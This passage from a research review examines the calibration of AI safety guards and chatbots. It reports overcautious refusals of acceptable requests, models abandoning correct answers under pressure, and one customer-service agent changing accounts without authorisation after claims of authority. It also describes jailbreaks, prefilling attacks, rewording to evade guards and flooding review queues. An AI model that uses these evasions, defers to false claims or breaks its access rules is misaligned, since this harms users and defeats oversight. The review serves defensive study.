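Further training greatly reduced DeBERTa's false alarms, but only on prompts similar to the new training data. The researchers had written 600 of the harmless test prompts, and adding 419 similar prompts to the training data cut the false alarm rate on those 600 from 48.1% to 0.1%. On the test prompts from public collections, the rate only fell from 31.4% to 31.0%.

The attacks in this benchmark are fixed, so the results show how many false alarms remain after calibration, not how well a calibrated detector resists an attacker who adapts. False alarms still matter for security because they limit how strict a detector can be. A company whose filter blocks a third of its security staff's questions will probably loosen it or turn it off.

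### Training guards to treat paraphrases alike

Another approach is to train the guard to be consistent across rewordings, which can improve calibration as a side effect. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) found that guards often change their verdict when someone rewords a reply. In one example, a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 98% probability of being safe, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 41%.

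Across six guards, between 36% and 75% of the replies that a guard confidently classified as unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it classified as safe, a change that would help an attacker. Less than 1% of the replies confidently classified as safe had a paraphrase classified as unsafe. Some of these changes may have been correct, because paraphrases don't always keep their meaning. A small language model checked the paraphrases, but on a standard test, only 64% of the pairs it approved were close in meaning according to human ratings. This rose to 92% when only its most confident approvals counted.

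The training method gives all paraphrases of a reply the same target. With n paraphrases that have safety probabilities pᵢ, it minimises

loss = (1/n) × Σᵢ |pᵢ − target|

Pinneri and Louizos choose the target according to how the paraphrases' scores are distributed. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. If a few look much less safe, it is the 75th, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th. With scores of 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.70 and 0.95, the target is 0.22, while the average is 0.46. Using the average as the target tended to push the scores upwards, which made the guards more consistent by making them more likely to label everything safe. The method needs no human labels.

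After this training, the guards changed their verdicts much less often, and accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by about 2.5% on average. The effect on ECE depended on the guard:

| Guard | ECE before training | ECE after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 28.3% | 18.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 25.6% | 18.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.3% | 42.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 48.3% | 44.4% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 4.7% | 8.9% |
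| Granite Guardian 8B | 8.7% | 12.7% |
| Average | 27.3% | 24.2% |

The largest relative drop in calibration error here is 35%, although the paper's summary gives 40%. The two Granite models started out well calibrated and got worse. The improvement in the others makes sense, because if two wordings with the same meaning get scores of 98% and 41%, the scores can't both be right. Bringing the scores together removes some of this error, but a guard can still give both wordings the same wrong score.

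Only the effect of consistency on calibration is well supported. Pinneri and Louizos describe an effect in both directions, because temperature scaling also seemed to reduce changes of verdict within some ranges of confidence. But as they acknowledge, scaling can't change a verdict at a threshold of 50%. It only moves replies between ranges, so each range contains different replies than before.

An attacker should gain less from rewording if the guard treats paraphrases alike. The experiments used natural paraphrases of replies and some playful styles, such as legal jargon and pirate talk, rather than attacks, so they don't test this directly. Results in those unfamiliar styles were mixed. The larger Llama Guard changed 37% of its confident "unsafe" verdicts, down from 58%, but 10% of its confident "safe" ones, up from 6%.

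### Sending doubtful cases to a slower check

Calibration is more useful when low confidence changes how a case is handled. If a guard sends its doubtful cases to a human, accurate probabilities help operators decide how many cases to send and estimate how many errors will remain among the rest.

The reviewer's cases are chosen by ranking the classifier's verdicts by confidence. Hu removed the least confident half of the items, to simulate handing them to a human, and measured the error rate on the remaining half. The error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma and from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5 32B. OLMo, the best calibrated of the ranked models, still had an error rate of 24.7% on the remaining half, because many of its errors were among its most confident verdicts. Temperature scaling would not change any of these figures, because it does not change the ranking.

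The models' stated confidence also shows that a better-calibrated signal can be worse at ranking. When Hu's models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, the ratings were better calibrated than the probabilities of the option letters, but for all six models the letter probabilities were better at identifying errors. A developer who chose the signal with the lower ECE would therefore send reviewers a less useful set of cases.

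In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard for this kind of routing. They rewrote each of 1,000 cases in up to five forms, including a prompt, a reply, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. If the guard is 95% confident about one form but gives the right label an average probability of only 70% on the others, the training lowers its confidence. The training penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence because a reviewer never sees the guard's confident mistakes but can catch its unnecessary doubts.

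On three benchmarks with unfamiliar kinds of input, this penalty reduced the average ECE from 30% to 8%. Temperature scaling, fitted on familiar kinds of input, reduced it only to 18%. The penalty barely changed F1, but it raised the share of cases the guard could decide without review from 34–42% to 73–78%. The uncalibrated guard was more accurate on the smaller share it decided, so calibration reduced reviewers' work but not the error rate of automated decisions.

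Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, route doubtful prompts to a slower program instead of a human. A small classifier reads the chatbot's internal activity and estimates the probabilities that a prompt is harmful or safe. If the two differ by no more than a limit δ, the prompt counts as uncertain. With δ = 0.4, for example, the uncertain band runs from 30% to 70%. Each prompt takes one of three routes:

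- **Harmful:** the system returns a fixed refusal.
- **Safe:** a copy of the chatbot answers. Its extra training teaches it to return to a refusal even after a harmful opening.
- **Uncertain:** the system compares the original chatbot with the copy at every word. If their predictions differ too much, it follows the copy, and otherwise it blends the two.

Most jailbreaks fell in the uncertain band. Prefilling attacks, in which the attacker supplies the opening of the chatbot's own reply, were spread across all three groups, and many of them looked safe to the classifier. This is why even the "safe" route uses the specially trained copy. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 8B with parts of the system removed:

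| Version | Prefilling | AutoDAN | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 17% | 23.0% |
| Routing, without the trained copy | 38.0% | 1% | 8.6% |
| Routing, without the word-by-word comparison | 35.8% | 3% | 21.9% |
| Full system | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Every prompt to the trained copy | 0.6% | 3% | 6.6% |
| Every prompt to the comparison | 5.8% | 0% | 0% |

Prefilling here uses the shortest of three openings. DeepInception is an attack based on nested fictional scenes. Sending every prompt to the word-by-word comparison stopped the AutoDAN and DeepInception attacks as well as the full system did, so the routing mainly saves computation by reserving the slow check for prompts that seem to need it.

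The classifier's probabilities don't have to be calibrated for this to work, because the developer can adjust δ instead. Calibration would help a developer choose δ by weighing the harm from errors against the effort of reviews, or keep the same limits after replacing the classifier.

### Confident errors and flooded queues

Routing is vulnerable to the confidence attacks described earlier, in which the classifier confidently rates a harmful prompt as safe and nobody checks it. The prefilling attacks nearly had this effect without being designed to, and better calibration on past traffic doesn't prevent it. A developer can reduce the risk by checking replies as well as prompts, or by reviewing a random sample of the prompts that the classifier confidently passes. That sample would reveal a widespread attack, though probably not a rare one.

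An attacker can also send more doubtful prompts than reviewers can check. Suppose a service receives 500 doubtful prompts a day and its reviewers can check 1,000. If the attacker sends another 9,500, the reviewers can check only a tenth of the total. If the system passes the unchecked prompts, each harmful prompt has a 90% chance of getting through. If it blocks them, 450 of the original 500 go unanswered, including many from legitimate users.

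Flooding may be the easier of the two attacks. In tests by Obadinma and colleagues on image classifiers, lowering a model's confidence took fewer queries than raising it, though nobody has shown that the same holds for guard models. Two defenses against flooding don't depend on calibration. An automated second check is harder to overwhelm than a human team, and limits on each account make flooding more difficult.

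### The judges that score jailbreaks

Researchers use the same kind of classifier to decide whether a jailbreak succeeded, and its errors can inflate or deflate any attack success rate based on its verdicts. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested whether changing the wrapping of a reply while leaving its harmful content intact could alter the verdict. These changes produced wrong verdicts from every general-purpose language model used as a judge but hardly affected a dedicated classifier. A small human audit confirmed that the altered replies were still harmful.

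The size of these errors varies enormously. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared two judges with human labels on 100 replies. A judge that searches for keywords wrongly counted 53.2% of the failed attacks as successes, while GPT-4 did so for 4.8%. Both missed 13.2% of the real successes. Using the earlier formula for the measured rate, a defence that cuts the true success rate from 50% to 10% would appear to cut it from 46% to 13% with GPT-4 as the judge, but only from 70% to 57% with the keyword judge. In general,

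measured difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

where TPR and FPR are the shares of real successes and of failures that the judge counts as successes. The keyword judge shrinks every difference to about a third of its true size, so it could hide a real effect of calibration on jailbreaks.

Two judges can also disagree about the same text. Of 12 million replies in *Escaping Alignment* (2026), one judge classified 0.3% as unsafe and another classified 4.4%. Such differences matter more because they vary from model to model. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that Llama Guard agreed with human labels on 93% of replies from Llama 3.1 8B but on only 79% of those from Qwen3 8B, which was barely better than chance. When two other judges scored Qwen3 8B, their attack success rates differed by about 30%.

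Judges may also react to the request instead of the reply. Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 blank replies to classify. On average, it assigned a blank reply a 63% probability of being safe after a safe prompt and 16% after an unsafe one. A judge with this bias would count some failed attacks as successes because the request was harmful.

These errors could especially distort experiments on calibration and jailbreaks, because training a chatbot to express its uncertainty may add caveats to its replies. If a judge mistakes the caveats for refusals, the measured jailbreak success rate falls even though the chatbot reveals just as much harmful information. Researchers can guard against this by having people label a sample of the chatbot's replies from before and after the training.

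One advantage of a calibrated judge is that averaging its probabilities would give an accurate attack success rate. If it gives each of 100 replies a 30% probability of being harmful, and 30 of them are, the average is the correct 30%, while counting only verdicts above 50% would give a rate of zero. But the judge has to be calibrated on the replies being scored, and Liu and colleagues found that a judge's calibration varies with the model that wrote them. One dedicated judge had an expected calibration error of 3% on replies from one chatbot and 30% on replies from another.

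## Whether a model's doubt makes it easier to persuade

If calibration makes an overconfident chatbot express doubt, for example by saying it is only 60% sure of an answer, a user might find it easier to talk the chatbot out of right answers, and perhaps out of refusals too. A persuader works within one conversation, unlike an attacker who keeps resending a request until the chatbot happens to comply.

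Doubt should make a model easier to persuade, but only with real evidence. Users can also persuade many models without evidence, because these models give a user's word more weight than it deserves. High confidence can hide this fault, so calibration can expose it without causing it.

### Evidence and pressure

Bayes' rule determines how far an argument against an answer should lower confidence in it:

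new odds = old odds × P(argument | answer right) / P(argument | answer wrong)

Suppose the argument is three times as likely to arise if the answer is wrong as if it is right. Hearing it should then cut the odds that the answer is right to a third. Someone who was 60% confident in the answer drops to 33% and should switch, while someone who was 95% confident drops only to 86% and should not.

If the speaker would make the same argument whether or not it were true, the two probabilities are equal and neither person's confidence should change. Repeating the argument adds nothing either. But a listener who mistakes each repetition for new 3-to-1 evidence would change as follows:

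| Starting confidence | After one repetition | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 14% | 5% |
| 95% | 86% | 68% | 41% |

The more confident listener gives way on the third repetition instead of the first. If that listener's answers are right only 60% of the time, calibration would lower its starting confidence from 95% to 60%. It would then respond properly to a good argument, but it would also give way sooner to an empty one. Giving way to empty arguments comes from misplaced trust in the speaker, which a developer would have to correct separately.

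Models can change their answers without new evidence. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) tested this by repeatedly telling models to think again, asking whether they were sure, or telling them they were wrong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was told it was wrong and the question was reworded each time, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 80% to 50% within six turns. If a model abandons a share *a* of its right answers on each turn and corrects a share *b* of its wrong ones, its accuracy eventually settles at *b* / (*a* + *b*), whatever it was at first. If both shares are 5%, accuracy drifts towards 50%.

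### How much weight models give to an opposing view

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared models with an ideal reasoner that follows Bayes' rule. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it that an adviser, another language model, disagreed and how often that adviser was right. The adviser was fictitious. With two options, an ideal reasoner switches only if its own confidence is below the adviser's accuracy.

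| Adviser's stated accuracy | An ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 50% confidence | 77% confidence |
| 60% | 60% confidence | 92% confidence |
| 70% | 70% confidence | 96% confidence |

Advice from a guesser moved Gemma's confidence about as much as 3-to-1 evidence should. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreeing advice changed it by about the right amount. Overconfident scores probably don't explain this, because the researchers had already applied temperature scaling to them.

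These tests hid Gemma's first answer from it. When the answer was visible, Gemma switched in 39% of cases instead of 85%. But showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 points, although it added no new information. Gemma gave too much weight to its own answer, which partly hid how much it over-deferred to others. Correcting only the first error would make Gemma easier to mislead.

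Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, attributed the same false claim to different sources and found that models followed credible-looking sources more often than the user. Claude Opus 5 adopted the claim 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a source described as trustworthy. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, so pleasing the user doesn't explain much of the effect.

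Opus 5 also resisted correct suggestions. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, and it accepted at most 54% of these, a figure that assumes it accepted no false ones. Shapira and colleagues note that a model might resist every source because it is more confident in its own answers. However, within the same model, instructions meant to reduce deference to users also reduced deference to good sources.

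*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari et al., 2025) tested whether calibration removes the extra weight that models give to a user's opinion. The paper compared the probability a model gave an outcome when the user predicted it with the probability it gave when a third party did. For Llama 3.2 3B, attributing the prediction to the user instead of a third party raised the log-odds by 0.62, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9. After calibration the increase was 0.61, and it changed little in the other models too.

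This result follows almost directly from the method, which multiplies both sets of odds by the same correction and so leaves their ratio unchanged. Training a smaller Llama model to follow Bayes' rule reduced the user's extra influence from 1.16 to 0.12, but also made the model respond much more to third parties.

A model can recognise bad evidence and still rely on it. Six models in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reliably detected fabricated statistics when they examined them in isolation, but accepted them when weighing several sources. Some noted in their reasoning that the statistics were fabricated and endorsed the source anyway.

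### Corrections and manipulation

A model that never changes its answer is impossible to mislead but also impossible to correct. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, therefore measured how often models gave way to users who were right, H, and to users who were wrong, F. Their measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. A model that gives way to 80% of right users and 25% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1.5. One that gives way equally often to both has a d′ of zero, whether it is stubborn or compliant.

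The two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8, and when the user was wrong, they gave way at most 25% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave way in 96 to 100% of conversations, whether the user was right or wrong. Visible doubt can't explain this, because the researchers kept only questions that a model answered the same way in all four tries.

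When users cited a source the model couldn't check, five of the seven models became more likely to give way, and four became worse at telling whether the user was right. More forceful wording had little effect, though the GPT-6 models gave way less often to stronger statements. When users escalated over several turns, models were usually most likely to give way on the first turn, so the gradual loss of confidence in the Bayesian example describes many failures poorly.

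### Persuasion on knowledge and safety questions

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, introduced DuET-PD, a test that covers both knowledge and safety. The models answered multiple-choice questions, and the safety questions each had one safe option. The researchers then spent three turns arguing against right answers or for the correction of wrong ones. These are averages over seven styles of persuasion:

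| Model | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers abandoned | Safety: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 85% | 12% | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 96% | 24% | 64% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86% | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 99% | 94% | 72% |

Under misleading persuasion, GPT-4o's accuracy on knowledge questions fell from 56% to 27%, so it kept about half of its correct answers. On safety questions its accuracy fell only from 85% to 75%, but it also rejected most valid corrections. Llama 3.1 8B was easier to persuade to give up a safe answer than to adopt one.

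Tan and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of better and worse replies. One version learned only to resist misleading arguments. The other, called Holistic DPO, also learned to accept valid corrections. The last column applies Basta and colleagues' measure to the results:

| Questions | Training | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | None | 94.2% | 71.7% | −1.0 |
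| Safety | Resistance only | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.2 |
| Safety | Holistic | 14.0% | 70.3% | 1.6 |
| Knowledge | None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 0.4 |
| Knowledge | Resistance only | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.4 |
| Knowledge | Holistic | 73.5% | 89.4% | 0.6 |

Resistance training made the model stubborn, while holistic training made it much better at telling good arguments from bad ones on safety questions. On knowledge questions, however, the holistically trained model still gave up nearly three quarters of its correct answers. The test used new questions but the same styles of persuasion as the training, so these results may not hold against an attacker who uses other kinds of argument.

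### Asking a model to state its confidence

In people, expressing an attitude repeatedly can strengthen it. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested whether asking language models to state their confidence has the same effect. Six models answered yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech, then read up to four persuasive messages containing false claims. After each message, the researchers asked the question again outside the recorded conversation. In a second version, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

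Asking models to rate their confidence lowered their average resistance to persuasion in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o mini's resistance fell by 18.7 percentage points on average. Qwen 2.5 7B's resistance on hate speech fell from 61% to 5%. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B often became more resistant, and Mistral's resistance on general facts rose by 36 points.

When a model changed its answer, its stated confidence had usually fallen over the preceding turns, from an average of 4.2. Answers with low initial confidence were more likely to change. Falling confidence could therefore alert a monitor that persuasion is working, even when the persuader isn't using the optimised wording that other researchers have used to lower stated confidence. But good evidence against an answer would also lower confidence, so a monitor couldn't use the decline to distinguish correction from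 manipulation.

The experiment changed whether models stated their confidence but didn't vary how accurate that confidence was, so it doesn't show that calibration weakens resistance. Huang and colleagues suggest that giving a rating might expose hidden uncertainty or interfere with the task of answering, but they did not test these explanations separately.

They also tried adversarial fine-tuning, using 400 examples per model in which a model had been persuaded. The table shows how often each model resisted on separate examples of the same kind, with the ratings in the last two columns. "Instruction" means telling the model to keep its correct answers.

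| Model | No defence | Instruction | Fine-tuned | No defence, with ratings | Fine-tuned, with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% | 46.0% | 98.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% | 27.2% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% | 21.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% | 19.4% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% | 11.4% | 17.3% |
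| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% | 15.6% | 30.5% |

Fine-tuning made GPT-4o mini almost impossible to persuade but barely helped Llama 3.3 70B, for which a simple instruction worked better. Different training procedures may explain part of this, since the researchers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o mini but fine-tuned the other models themselves. They did not test whether the fine-tuned models still accepted valid corrections. GPT-4o mini's 98.6% could therefore partly reflect a resistance to valid corrections, which resistance training produced in DuET-PD.

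### Reasoning models under repeated challenges

A model that reasons step by step might have better grounds for keeping its answer. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine reasoning models by challenging their correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Each conversation contained eight challenges in random order, including simple doubt, insults, claims of expertise and the suggestion of a specific wrong answer.

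Eight of the nine models were significantly more consistent than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering. GPT-5.1 changed its answer at least once on 33 of 578 questions. Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy of the nine but changed its answer at least once on 347 of 664. It often recovered, and it averaged 86% accuracy over the eight rounds.

Li and colleagues sorted the failures into five groups:

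| Failure | What preceded it | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Self-doubt | Simple questioning or disagreement | 338 |
| Social conformity | Claims of expertise, consensus or agreement | 337 |
| Emotional susceptibility | Disappointment or insults | 278 |
| Reasoning fatigue | Repeated changes or a late collapse | 239 |
| Suggestion hijacking | A specific wrong answer | 155 |

The first two make up half of the cases. "Self-doubt" mostly describes the challenge and the model's hedging language, so the count doesn't show that low confidence caused a quarter of the failures.

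The researchers then tested a defence called Confidence-Aware Response Generation, which records the model's confidence beside each earlier answer for the model to use in later replies. It had made ordinary chat models more consistent in earlier work but didn't help here. GPT-5.1's average accuracy was 98.5% without the defence, 98.3% with confidence taken from the words of its answer, and 98.9% with random numbers in place of the real confidences. With so few errors to prevent, these small differences are weak evidence that random numbers are better, but they show that the real confidences added nothing useful.

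The model's confidence scores were also poor at identifying errors. They averaged 93.5%, and their AUROC was 0.57, little better than guessing. The model abandoned 9.3% of the 193 right answers in the lowest third by confidence and 6.2% of the 193 in the highest third, a difference of only six answers. The defence might be useful if the scores were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but rescaling every score by the same rule would not improve that.

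### Changed answers and forbidden actions

Most of these tests measure whether a model changes its answer to a question. A model that wrongly agrees that Venus is the Red Planet hasn't necessarily become more willing to help with a crime.

Basta and colleagues tested whether models could be persuaded to change their answers and to break a rule. In the second experiment, the models acted as customer-service agents that could change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models never made an unauthorised change, including Llama 3.3 70B, which had changed its answer to nearly every question in the first experiment. Ministral 3 3B broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, and 45 of these followed a claim of authority. How readily a model changed its answers therefore did not predict whether it would break the rule.

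*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found a gap between what models said and what they did. It used moral dilemmas and safety requests on which different models disagreed. After ten rounds of persuasion, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 73% of cases but its choice of action in only 43%. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position in 27% of cases and its choice of action in 38%. These figures are not jailbreak success rates, because the shifts could go in either direction and some may have made a model more cautious.

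### Doubt about a user's intent

Persuasion matters most for jailbreaks when a request could be legitimate or harmful depending on who is asking. With the earlier penalties of 7 for helping with a harmful request and 3 for refusing a harmless one, a system should refuse when the probability of harm is above 30%.

If a system estimates a 40% chance of harm and the user then gives a reason that legitimate users offer three times as often as malicious ones, the odds of harm fall from 0.67 to 0.22. The probability is then 18%, so the system should now help. If the estimate had started at 90%, the same reason would lower it only to 75%, and the system should still refuse. If a missed harm were weighted at 97 instead of 7, the threshold for refusing would fall to 3%, and the system should refuse in both cases.

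An invented reason is a problem because it is easy to make up. If 30% of legitimate users and 10% of malicious ones give the same reason, it is 3-to-1 evidence of good intent. Once attackers learn that it works, 60% of them might use it. It would then be 2-to-1 evidence of *bad* intent and should raise the estimated probability that the user is malicious from 40% to 57%. A system calibrated on earlier conversations would still lower that estimate to 18% and help. Its calibration has failed on the new inputs, again because it trusts a claim that no longer indicates good intent.

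A model's estimate of the user's intent affects how often it refuses. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes an internal signal in a language model that represents the user's apparent intent. The signal predicted refusals, and changing it changed how often the model refused the same request. But even strong changes did not eliminate refusals, so the content of the request also matters.

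The effect of stating a purpose for a request varies widely between current models. *CyberDualEval* (2026) added an educational, defensive or other professional context to 50 cybersecurity tasks. Three of the five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, changed little. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly refused 54.5% of risky requests without the added context, but only 20.8% to 50.6% with it, depending on the context. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every risky request with or without the context, but the share of acceptable requests it helped with fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%.

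Asking the user for proof may not help. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes asked for authorisation documents, which users can easily forge. The customer-service agents in Basta and colleagues' test had better evidence, because the report on the user's identity came from the system, not from the user.
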